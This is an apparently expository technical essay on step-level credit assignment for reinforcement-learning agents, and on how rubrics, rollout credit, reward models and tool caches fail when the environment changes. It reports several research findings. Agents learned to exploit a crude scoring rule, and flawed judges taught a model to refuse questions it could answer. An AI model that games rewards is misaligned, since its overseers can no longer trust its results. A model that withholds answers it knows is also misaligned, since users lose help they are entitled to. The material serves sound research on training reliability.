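Developers can keep criteria valid for longer by describing what has to be true instead of what the agent has to do. After the tool update, "the agent looked up the order" is no longer a correct criterion, but "the refund matches the order and the amount owed" still is. The refund criterion is also harder to satisfy with an action that accomplishes nothing. If code checks it against the shop's records, new wording in the tool's replies won't affect the check, although a change in the records' format could.

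However, a criterion that describes a state can also become irrelevant. "The agent has the correct order details" was still true after the update, but the refund no longer depended on it. The criteria closest to the final result stay valid through the most changes, but they give the least information about the earlier steps. In the extreme case, the rubric checks only the outcome, and the agent again gets one score at the end.

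Some rules also concern only the procedure, so breaking them doesn't change the result. In Mohammadi's support desk, an agent that skips the eligibility check on a full-price refund still refunds the right amount, so a check of the final refund would miss the violation. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* proposes turning each clause of a policy into a condition that code can test against recorded events, and leaving only the unclear clauses to interpretation. For the refund agent, one condition would be that the shop's system issued a valid code for the order before the refund went through. If the shop later drops this requirement, the developer only has to remove that condition, but someone still has to notice that the rule has changed.

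## What happens to rollout credit when the environment changes

New continuations run on the updated refund tool, so they should show that the lookup no longer helps. Suppose the shop now puts the authorisation code in the agent's instructions, but the agent still often enters it in the wrong field. The developer runs 32 continuations from the customer's message, as before. The refund is correct in 10 of the 16 with the lookup and 10 of the 16 without it, so the lookup's measured credit has fallen from +0.50 to zero.

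With sixteen continuations of each kind, the 95% interval for the lookup's credit runs from −0.34 to +0.34, which is too wide to show that the lookup is useless. The interval for the 0.50 fall in credit runs from about 0.05 to 0.95, so the developer can be fairly confident that the lookup helps less than it did, which is reason enough to stop using the old figure.

### When every continuation fails

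Suppose the agent has to request the code itself and never does. All 32 continuations fail, and the lookup's credit is again zero. This zero means something different, because every other step the agent takes also gets zero and nothing in the results shows that the request is missing. Reporting the success rates along with their difference would at least let the developer distinguish the two cases.

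Rollouts can evaluate a new action, but something else has to propose it if the agent rarely tries it. If the agent requests a code in 1% of continuations and then succeeds 90% of the time, about three in four sets of 32 continuations will contain no success. If someone adds "request a code" to the alternatives, continuations will show that it raises the success rate by 0.90.

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the proposal can matter for programming agents. In its experiment, an agent reviewed its failed attempts and the output of the failed tests, chose a step to return to, and wrote a new action for it. The system then restored the state and let the agent continue. With GPT-5.6 Luna, this solved 85.8% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, compared with 42.5% for a single attempt. The agent solved only 49.6% when it returned to a chosen step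 without a new action written for it, and 53.1% when the review included only whether each attempt had passed. The test output served much the same purpose as the refund tool's message that a code is missing.

How often continuations succeed after a change also depends on the agent. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested five models in a grid game with hidden rules, unreliable observations and conditions that shift during play. Four of the models won between 22% and 50% of their games, depending on the size of the grid. Qwen3 won one of 50 games on the smallest grid and none of 100 on the larger ones. Continuations by the first four would succeed often enough to compare steps, while almost all of Qwen3's would fail. All the difficulties were present at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of the shifts.

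### Saved values describe the old tool

The credit that the developer saved before the update stays at +0.50. A step's value is a prediction about the rest of the episode, so a change to the refund tool, which the agent uses last, can make the values of all earlier steps wrong. The change would not affect a rubric criterion about greeting the customer politely.

A process reward model trained on continuations from before the environment changed has the same weakness as an outdated rubric, because it scores new steps by their text. It would probably still predict a 75% chance of success after a lookup and 25% after copying the details.

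The harm these predictions do depends on how the training code uses them. If it treats the old difference of +0.50 as the lookup's advantage, every update pushes the agent towards a useless step. In the safer arrangement, based on the proof by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, later rewards offset the old difference, so the outdated predictions can make learning noisier or slower but don't permanently favour the lookup.

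### A reward model on tasks it never saw

The best available evidence on how rollout-trained reward models cope with new environments comes from Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*. They collected step values in WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. Their agent explored each task as a tree, and the average result of complete runs from a state served as its value. A model with 8 billion parameters learned to predict these values. The researchers then used it to choose the best of five attempts on six kinds of task that had supplied none of its labels:

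| Unseen task | Single attempt | Reward model's choice of five | Prompted judge's choice of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (grid world) | 52.1 | 70.6 | 58.3 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 22.5 | 30.0 | 20.3 |
| PDDL (planning games) | 37.7 | 33.3 | 22.9 |
| Maze | 52.0 | 80.0 | 72.0 |
| ToolQuery (finding information) | 76.1 | 82.1 | 83.1 |
| ToolOperation (to-do lists and spreadsheets) | 41.6 | 43.9 | 41.9 |

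The reward model helped on five of the six, and its simple average was 56.7, compared with 47.0 for a single attempt and 49.8 for the judge. Some of what it learned from rollout labels evidently carries over to other environments. However, the judge was an untrained model of the same size, and a stronger judge might have done better.

The failures are harder to predict. On PDDL, using the reward model to choose among attempts gave worse results than making a single attempt. When it chose among attempts by a different agent, Qwen2.5-14B, the ToolQuery score fell from 80.0 to 48.3. The average over all tasks didn't reveal this drop, because it rose from 52.1 to 59.3.

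The results also depended on which environment the labels came from. A reward model trained only on WebShop raised the SciWorld score by 16.3 points, while one trained on SciWorld itself raised it by 14.4. One trained only on ALFWorld lowered the WebShop score by 2.1 points and barely changed the SciWorld score. Xia and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld's labels were less informative because they recorded only success or failure, while those from the other two environments also recorded partial progress.

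In another test, closer to a software update, the researchers changed the action names in ALFWorld's instructions in five ways. When the reward model chose among an agent's attempts, the success rate stayed between 48.5% and 54.5%, compared with 54.5% under the original names. Under one of the changes, the success rates of two agents trained on ALFWorld fell from above 60% to below 6%. But the agent used with the reward model had not been trained on ALFWorld, so some of the stability probably came from the agent.

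Renaming an action doesn't change its effect, but the refund tool's update removed the lookup's benefit while keeping its name. The reward model is unlikely to detect such a change if it relies mainly on the agent's actions, as its scores suggest. Removing the environment's replies from its input lowered its overall score only from 61.5 to 61.2, and removing the agent's reasoning as well lowered it to 58.3.

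### Restoring the text, the model and the environment

New continuations avoid these problems only if the replay is sound. Feeding the earlier text back to the model is the easiest way to return to a step, but it doesn't restore the model's exact internal state. A model stores intermediate results for each token as it writes. Recomputing them from the text does the same arithmetic in a different order, which can cause small rounding differences that change which token comes next.

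In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured how re-feeding text affects token credit on elementary mathematics problems, at tokens where the model had been unsure. He estimated each token's credit twice by continuing from the stored internal state, with identical settings, and once from re-fed text. In the main test, re-feeding changed whether the credit was positive, zero or negative in 33.8% of cases, compared with 15.1% for the identical repeat, excluding tokens that got zero credit every time. Across six settings, repetition alone caused 9–23% disagreement, and re-feeding caused 14 to 28 percentage points more.

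Most of the changes were to or from zero, and the average shift was too small to distinguish from none. Re-fed text is therefore a minor problem for training, which averages over many steps. It matters more to a developer who replays a few steps before and after an update, because some credits will change even if the update had no effect. Repeating the replays in the old environment shows how much change to expect from noise. Matteson also found that all three sets of estimates were identical when the software performed the arithmetic in the same order regardless of how the server grouped its requests.

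Neither method restores anything outside the model, such as a package that a programming agent installed earlier. Liu and colleagues therefore save the whole disk after every turn, along with the agent's conversation so far. They also ban background processes, so nothing that matters exists only in the machine's memory.

Without such a ban, a replay has to restore running programs too. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, point out that restoring only the files leaves programs with a memory of contents that no longer exist, while restoring only the programs leaves them working with files that have since changed. Their system restores both in an average of 1.86 milliseconds, compared with 14.2 seconds for restarting the agent and repeating its earlier actions. Restoring the state for eight continuations from each of 30 steps, one after another, would take less than half a second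 with their system and about 57 minutes with restarts.

### Payments, messages and live websites

Restoring a snapshot of one machine does not undo what the agent did elsewhere. In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that corrects a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring the local files removes the report but leaves the corrections in the database. For each remote change it supports, their system records an action that undoes the change, such as writing the old values back. It runs these actions when the agent returns to an earlier point.

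The shop could likewise charge the customer again after each trial refund, but the records would then show two transactions, and the customer may have received two emails. The new charge also relies on the same kind of interface as the refund, so an update to the refund tool could break both. *Always-On Agents (2026)*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, notes that payments and messages often can't be literally undone. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers provide any way to roll back.

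Developers can also hold external actions until they decide which run to keep, as *Fork, Explore, Commit (2026)* suggests. This prevents unwanted payments, but the payment service can't reply to a refund request while it is held. The continuation then needs an invented reply, which may follow the old rules.

*Tracking State Footprints (2026)* proposes that outside services label everything an agent does for one task, so that they can reverse it all together, and offer lightweight private copies for trial runs. Current databases are not ready to supply such copies at the scale that agents' searches require. *Agentic Data Environments (2026)* tested five databases with hundreds or thousands of short-lived copies, and none completed the benchmark.

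Live websites pose a further difficulty because they change on their own. The problems Zhang lists include pages that load differently between visits, request limits, and hidden session data. Of the 42 credit methods he examined in detail, 19 had an explicit mechanism for handling limited replay.

New continuations can still mix two environments if they run at different times. Suppose the developer runs all 16 continuations with the lookup on Monday, and 12 succeed. The shop installs the new tool overnight, and all 16 continuations without the lookup fail on Tuesday because the agent has no code. The lookup appears to deserve +0.75, but part of that difference comes from running the two sets on different days. Running the continuations in simultaneous pairs, one with the lookup and one without, avoids most of this error. It also helps when search results change from hour to hour.

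### Caches and simulators that preserve the old rules

Developers often handle unstable tools by storing their replies or simulating the tools. Both approaches make replay more repeatable and use fewer resources, as methods such as TWICE require. But a stored reply reflects the environment at the time it was recorded, even if the environment has since changed.

*TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria et al., 2026) describes a cache for tool calls that avoids one kind of outdated reply. If an agent reads a file, edits it and reads it again, a simple cache would return the old contents the second time because the command is the same. TVCACHE reuses a reply only if the agent's entire history of tool calls matches an earlier one, apart from calls that a developer has marked as changing nothing. In tests, it supplied up to 70% of replies and cut the median tool-call time by a factor of up to 6.9, without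 reducing rewards during training.

A matching history guarantees the right reply only if the agent's calls are the only thing that changes the environment. The cache also keeps replies from one round of training to the next. If the shop updates its refund tool between rounds, an agent that looks up an order and issues a refund in the old way still matches a stored history, so the cache returns the old confirmation. If the outcome checker reads the same stored results, it counts the refund as a success, and the lookup keeps its credit of +0.50 even though the continuations are new.

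A simulator built before the update has the same effect, and so does a snapshot that includes the old refund software. Repeating the agent's actions from the beginning is slower, but it runs them on the new tool if they still work there. If they don't, the old episode can't be reproduced in the new environment, and the developer has to collect new episodes.

The simplest protection is to store the tool's version with each reply and discard replies from other versions. Since outside services don't always announce updates, a developer can also send some calls to the live tool and compare its replies with the stored ones. If an update affects 5% of calls, 59 randomly chosen comparisons have a 95% chance of including at least one affected call. This comparison works for tools that only return information, but testing a refund tool this way would issue a real payment.

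### When the outcome checker is wrong

An outdated outcome checker can distort the credit of every step because it grades every continuation, whereas an outdated rubric criterion gives the wrong credit only to the steps that match it. If the new refund tool records amounts in cents and the checker still expects whole dollars, the checker fails every refund and every step gets zero credit.

Smaller errors are harder to notice. Let *α* be the share of correct refunds that the checker rejects and *β* the share of incorrect refunds that it accepts. If the true success rate after a step is *p*, the measured rate is

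$$\tilde p = (1-\alpha)\,p + \beta\,(1-p),$$

and if the error rates are the same after both actions, the measured credit is

$$\tilde p_a - \tilde p_{a'} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,(p_a-p_{a'}).$$

With error rates *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 0.1, a true effect of +0.50 appears as +0.25. If the two rates add up to more than 1, helpful steps appear harmful. All the credits shrink or reverse together, so comparing steps with one another won't reveal the error.

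The errors can also depend on the action. If the checker still requires a record that the agent looked up the order, refunds made without a lookup fail the check even when they are correct, and the lookup earns credit for satisfying the checker. After an update, a developer therefore has to check some refunds by hand, both with and without the lookup, before trusting any new rollout credit.

### Comparing matching states in ordinary episodes

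If replay is impossible, a developer can compare episodes the agent has already run. *RTMC* (Wang, Zheng and Xu, 2026) relies on attempts at the same task often passing through similar states. It gives each state a signature, a short code for what the agent has done so far. For software repair, the signature includes which parts of each file the agent has read, what it has edited and how many tests have passed or failed. Another code describes the action. A step's credit is the average result of the attempts that took the same action from the same state, minus the average result of all attempts that reached that state.

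If eight refund attempts start from the same message, and three of the four with a lookup succeed but only one of the four without it does, the lookup gets a credit of 0.75 − 0.50 = +0.25, which is the success rate with the lookup minus the rate across all eight attempts. This estimates the difference between states without any extra continuations.

A model trained with RTMC solved 52.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, 3.2 percentage points more than one trained with GRPO. But RTMC also used small fixed rewards for valid commands and for testing changes. GRPO with similar rewards reached 50.4%, so matching states may account for only 1.8 points of the gain, or nine of the 500 issues.

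With eight attempts per task, most states occur in only one attempt and offer nothing to compare. Both averages equal that attempt's result, and the credit is zero. Wang and colleagues therefore mix the state's average with the success rate of the whole group, *R̄*, giving the latter the weight of two extra attempts. Leaving aside the step rewards and discounting, a state that appears once in an attempt with result *R* then gets

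$$R - \frac{R + 2\bar R}{3} = \frac{2}{3}\,(R-\bar R).$$

This is two-thirds of the attempt's ordinary group score before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Most steps therefore share the credit of the whole attempt, and only steps with matches get credit of their own. Without this adjustment, the model solved 49.7%.

RTMC recalculates its averages for each group of attempts, so they describe the new environment as soon as all the attempts come from it. But the signatures stay the same, because people wrote them for particular tools. If the refund agent's signature doesn't record whether it has a code, attempts with and without one look like the same state. A refund call might succeed every time with a code and never without one, yet both would get the same average. Wang and colleagues describe this as a general risk of signatures that are too coarse.

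Signatures can also become too detailed. If the new tool adds a unique request number to every reply and the signature includes it, no two attempts will match after their first tool call. The credit then falls back to the shared score of the whole attempt, which is less informative but doesn't favour the lookup in particular. A developer can detect this by tracking the share of states that occur in more than one attempt, which would drop sharply after the update. Tracking this share won't reveal states that the signature wrongly merges, because merging keeps the share the same or raises it.

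## Whether agents trained on each kind of credit do well in new environments

Accurate credit in training doesn't guarantee that an agent will do well in a new environment, so a developer has to test it there. If the shop moves its refund agent to the hotel's booking desk, the agent brings only the habits it learned in training. Even with accurate credit, it could have learned a habit that helps only in the shop, such as looking up every order number. An agent trained on flawed credit could still have learned one that helps almost anywhere, such as reading error messages.

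### From phone apps to a bank

Gandhi and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.6-27B on AppWorld's 90 training tasks. They then tested it, without further training, on 97 τ-bench tasks that involve serving customers of a simulated bank. AppWorld's harder test set differs less from the training tasks than τ-bench does, but it includes apps that never appeared in training. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three attempts at each task. The last column counts only tasks completed in all three attempts.

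| Training | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, new apps | Bank | Bank, all three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 | 7.2 |
| True outcome (GRPO) | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 | 9.3 |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 | 8.9 |
| Fixed rubric, step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 | 18.7 | 7.9 |
| Regenerated rubrics | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 | 9.3 |
| Regenerated rubrics, step credit (DRACO) | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 | 8.6 |

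DRACO raised success on the bank tasks by 4.6 points, but 3.9 points came from the regenerated rubrics alone. Step credit added the other 0.7 points, less than one task out of 97, and slightly lowered the share of tasks that the agent completed every time. With a fixed rubric, step credit lowered both the success rate and that share.

Differences this small may well be due to chance. Each trained agent's score is an average over three late checkpoints from one training run. Across those checkpoints, the bank scores of the two agents with regenerated rubrics had standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.0 points. Gandhi and colleagues did not measure how much scores would differ in a second training run. All four rubric agents beat the agent trained on true outcomes, but only by one to three tasks.

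With regenerated rubrics, step credit raised the success rate by 3.2 points on the normal AppWorld tasks, but by only 2.2 with new apps and 0.7 on the bank tasks. It more clearly shortened the bank episodes, from 30.1 turns to 27.9. The agents' tendency to finish sooner seems to have carried over better than their higher success rate.

A large gain in the training environment doesn't guarantee a large gain elsewhere. DRACO raised an older model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from 35.7% to 62.9% on the normal AppWorld tasks but only from 3.4% to 4.0% on the bank tasks. The highest bank score, 21.1%, came from an agent whose own model did the judging, but it scored 4.2 points below DRACO on the normal AppWorld tasks.

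Similarities in an agent's behaviour across environments may help predict which ones will benefit from training. *RISED* (Wang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent only on WebShop and regularly tested it on ALFWorld, AppWorld and a set of database tasks. A judge tagged each attempt with behaviours from a list of 82, such as repeating a failed action. The agent tended to improve more in environments where the behaviours more closely matched those in WebShop, with a Spearman correlation of 0.60. Comparing training gradients instead gave only 0.18. The good behaviours alone gave −0.52 and the mistakes alone 0.04, so the result depends on combining them. With only three other environments, this is at most a promising lead. The test also used rubrics only to describe behaviour, not to assign credit, so it doesn't show which kind of step credit transfers better.

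### New rooms with the same chores

The step scores of Fan and colleagues produced a much larger gain, though the environment changed much less. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 420 ALFWorld episodes in rooms used in training and 420 in new rooms. GiGPO, one of their baselines, compares steps that different attempts took from the same state, using only the attempts' outcomes. All figures are success rates averaged over three training runs.

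| Training | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| GRPO with step scores (DM-PRM) | 90.0% | 92.9% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% |
| GiGPO with step scores | 91.3% | 93.5% |

In new rooms, the step scores raised GRPO's success rate by 29.2 points, with a 95% interval from 23.4 to 35.1. But they also raised it by 23.7 points in familiar rooms, and plain GRPO lost only 2.6 points in the new ones. The rooms and their contents changed, but the six types of chore and the commands stayed the same. This is like giving the refund agent new customers but the same refund tool. GiGPO reached 86.6% without a judge, so most of the gain over GRPO did not require one.

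The gain may have carried over because step scores taught the agent to search. With step scores, 37.5% of its steps went to a place it had not yet visited, compared with 14.0% under GRPO. Fan and colleagues asked the scoring model to count a visit to an unsearched place as progress, and searching is useful in any room where the agent doesn't know where things are.

A small change to that question may matter more in new rooms than in familiar ones. Another version also gave credit for returning to a known place if the agent then did something useful there. After 60 rounds of training, agents scored 72.1% in familiar rooms with the original wording and 72.9% with the new wording. In new rooms, they scored 82.9% with the original and 77.1% with the new wording, but each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance. Agents trained with the crude rule they learned to exploit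 scored only 5.2% in new rooms at the same stage, compared with 26.4% for GRPO.

The 13-point gain from step scores in WebShop was measured on a test in which 91% of the shopping requests also appear in training. Fan and colleagues therefore ran another test with 500 requests kept out of training. Step scores raised the success rate there from 69.2% to 77.0%, with one run per method, though the products still overlapped with those in training. The same scoring model worked in both WebShop and ALFWorld, but they trained a separate agent for each, so no agent had to work in both environments.

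### New questions for the same search tool

For rollout credit, the best evidence comes from the search agents of Surio and colleagues. They trained the agents on questions from two collections and tested them on those two and five others. TWICE, their method, is forking with shared random numbers, and *VinePPO* again uses two continuations per state. AT²PO arranges its attempts as a tree and compares the branches. Averaging the published scores by group gives the following percentages of exactly correct answers:

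| Method | Tokens generated, relative to GRPO | Familiar collections, 3B model | New collections, 3B model | New collections, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.00 | 40.2 | 36.3 | 41.3 |
| GRPO, twice as many attempts | 2.00 | 41.0 | 36.9 | 41.9 |
| Ordinary forks | 1.70 | 42.9 | 39.3 | 43.7 |
| *VinePPO* | 3.20 | 43.3 | 39.8 | 44.1 |
| AT²PO | 1.00 | 43.6 | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| TWICE | 1.70 | 45.1 | 41.7 | 45.9 |

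With the smaller model, TWICE beat GRPO by 4.9 points on the familiar collections and 5.4 on the new ones, so the benefit carried over fully. The size of the gain depended more on how many searches a question needed. Among the new collections, the gain was 9.3, 5.0 and 8.0 points on the three whose questions need several searches, and 2.4 points on each of the two with simpler questions.

Extra tokens alone don't explain TWICE's lead, since doubling GRPO's attempts added only 0.6 points on the new collections. But AT²PO achieved about two-thirds of the gain with no extra tokens.

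This change is mild too, because the search tool and its copy of Wikipedia stayed the same. TWICE also led ordinary forks by 1.7 points in the test that randomly replaced passages, which made the tool less reliable without changing how it works.

DRACO, DM-PRM and TWICE can't be ranked from their published results, because the models range from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the tasks have little in common, and each method has its own baseline. No published study appears to train the same agent on rubric credit and on rollout credit with equal compute and then change the environment.

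Giving both methods the same number of updates would not make such a comparison fair, because the time and money an update takes depend on the method. In *TRIAGE* (2026), a judge assesses each segment of an attempt, and one update takes about 1.9 times as long as with GRPO, so 150 updates take as long as 255 to 285 GRPO updates. DRACO's judge cost $1,607 for 100 updates, or $316 when the agent's own model did the judging.

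### Spreading the credit evenly

Both kinds of step credit assume that an agent learns more when the credit goes to the steps that mattered. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, put this to the test with Qwen3-14B on the retail tasks in tau2-bench. In each of five repetitions, they collected 48 attempts and trained several copies of the agent on exactly those attempts. Each attempt had an advantage *A*, based on how many entries in the shop's database ended up correct. The copies differed in how they divided it:

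- **Evenly.** Every turn received *A*.
- **By progress.** If *d<sub>t</sub>* is the improvement in the database at turn *t*, that turn received

$$a_t = A \cdot \frac{d_t}{\sum_k d_k}.$$

- **At random.** The same shares went to randomly chosen turns.

Zhou and colleagues tested agents on 19 new tasks and measured the share of the required database changes that each made correctly. The untrained agent scored 0.522. The agent trained with even credit scored 0.563, while those trained with progress credit and random credit scored 0.510 and 0.513. Concentrating the credit removed the benefit of training, and choosing the steps that made progress was no better than choosing steps at random. The random version ran in only four of the five repetitions. In those four, it scored 0.014 higher than progress credit, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.10, so choosing the right steps could still have a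 modest benefit.

This is because, in 98% of attempts, all the progress measurable from the database occurred at a single turn, usually the final change to an order. But a successful attempt needed a chain of 5 to 8 tool calls, and the earlier ones only read information. For the refund agent, all the credit would go to the refund call and none to the lookup that supplied the order number.

Zhou and colleagues describe this with the ratio

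$$V = \frac{k}{C},$$

where *C* is the number of steps the task requires and *k* is the number that receive visible credit. With one visible step out of 5 to 8, *V* is between 0.12 and 0.20. In a small simulation where each step depended on the ones before it, concentrated credit beat even credit only when *V* was above about 0.8.

The random version makes this explanation testable. Progress credit favours particular steps and also reaches fewer steps than even credit, so comparing only those two versions can't separate the effects. Moving the same shares to random turns keeps the credit just as concentrated but removes the information about which turns made progress. If progress credit does no better than this random version, that information did not help. The main comparisons for DRACO, DM-PRM and TWICE include no such control, so their gains alone don't prove that the credit went to the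 right steps.

The even version in this experiment also gave more total credit, because every turn received the full *A*. A cap on the size of each update kept the updates equally large but did not equalize the total credit. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test in which every version gave the same total credit, and they repeated it 20 times. This test used another model, ToolACE-2-8B, and a benchmark whose checker examines the system after every user request.

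| Turns that received credit | Number of turns | Success compared with even credit |
|---|---|---|
| The one with the most visible progress | 1 | −4.8 points |
| All with visible progress | about 3 | −1.7 points |
| Randomly chosen | about 3 | −0.3 points |
| All with a tool call | 5 to 6 | +1.0 point |

Only the first of these differences is clearly distinguishable from zero. Still, the trend supports the explanation, because agents did better as more of the necessary steps received credit. In a smaller test with Qwen3-8B, Zhou and colleagues credited each turn with all the progress from that point on. This method, which passes credit back to the early steps, did about as well as even credit.

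DM-PRM and TWICE partly avoid the problem because they add step credit to the shared GRPO advantage, so every step still receives some credit. When Surio and colleagues removed the shared advantage from TWICE, average accuracy across all seven collections fell from 42.7% to 41.7%. DRACO replaces the shared advantage, but it treats uncited steps as average, so it usually credits more than one step.

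Each comparison in the experiment covers only one update, and the effect could grow or disappear over a full training run. The progress measure identified useful steps poorly because it could not register a lookup. Zhou and colleagues did not test a learned judge or rollout credit, either of which could credit the lookup. The test tasks came from the same benchmarks as the training tasks, so the results show how well agents learn but provide little evidence about transfer.

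### Blind spots that spread to new questions

If a judge is wrong about a whole class of steps, spreading credit over more steps does not correct it. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied what happens to such mistakes after training. Models were trained to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

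In one experiment, a strict judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. Among the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 of these correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of the 12. Before training, the model could name 187 other former-state capitals, none of which appeared in the training questions. Afterwards it refused to name 98% of them, but still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals. When the reply "I don't know" was blocked, the model gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused, so training had not erased the answers.

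To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance set the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand and left the others unchanged. With a more lenient grader, the model refused 5% of the new capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all.

Mistakes without a pattern did not spread to new questions in this way. One artificial grader rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions were answers this grader would reward. On new questions the figure was 35–36%, as expected by chance. Knowledge of individual answers barely spread either. Training with graders that had the correct answers added only about one corrected answer per hundred new questions.

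The damage from a judge's blind spot depends on how strict the judge is. At its default setting, the judge in the first experiment caused no refusals of former-state capitals, but the models trained with it also failed to learn when to abstain. When four judges each accepted as many answers as the answer key did, two of them led Llama to refuse about 40% of the capitals, and the other two led it to refuse 3% and 7%. Combining judges did not prevent the problem, as a strict majority vote of five led Llama to refuse 95%. None of this was visible in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate, so a developer would have to check the results for each kind of question.

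If training on graded steps works like training on graded answers, a rubric that wrongly penalises refunds without a lookup could teach the agent to avoid all refunds, and the agent might be as cautious in the hotel environment. But Yue and Vance graded short answers and did not establish whether blind spots spread in open-ended tasks. An agent's steps also depend on one another, unlike separate trivia questions.

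Rollout credit could also pass on a blind spot from the outcome checker. On one set of questions, the answer key rejected 37–39% of the correct answers, across all kinds of question. After training on these questions, Llama refused 70% of new questions and scored below the untrained model.

Training on individual steps can also fail when the judge is missing information it needs. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, five agents were trained on a judge's comparisons to land a simulated craft on the left side. Before training, the judge had correctly preferred a left landing to a right one in 98% of pairs, but all five agents crashed in every test. The descriptions given to the judge left out the craft's speed and whether its legs touched the ground, so the judge could not distinguish a near-landing from a high-speed crash. Early in training, almost every comparison was between two crashes, and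 the check before training had not covered such pairs. With revised descriptions, the agents landed in 27% of tests and crashed in 30%, and 99% of their landings were on the left.
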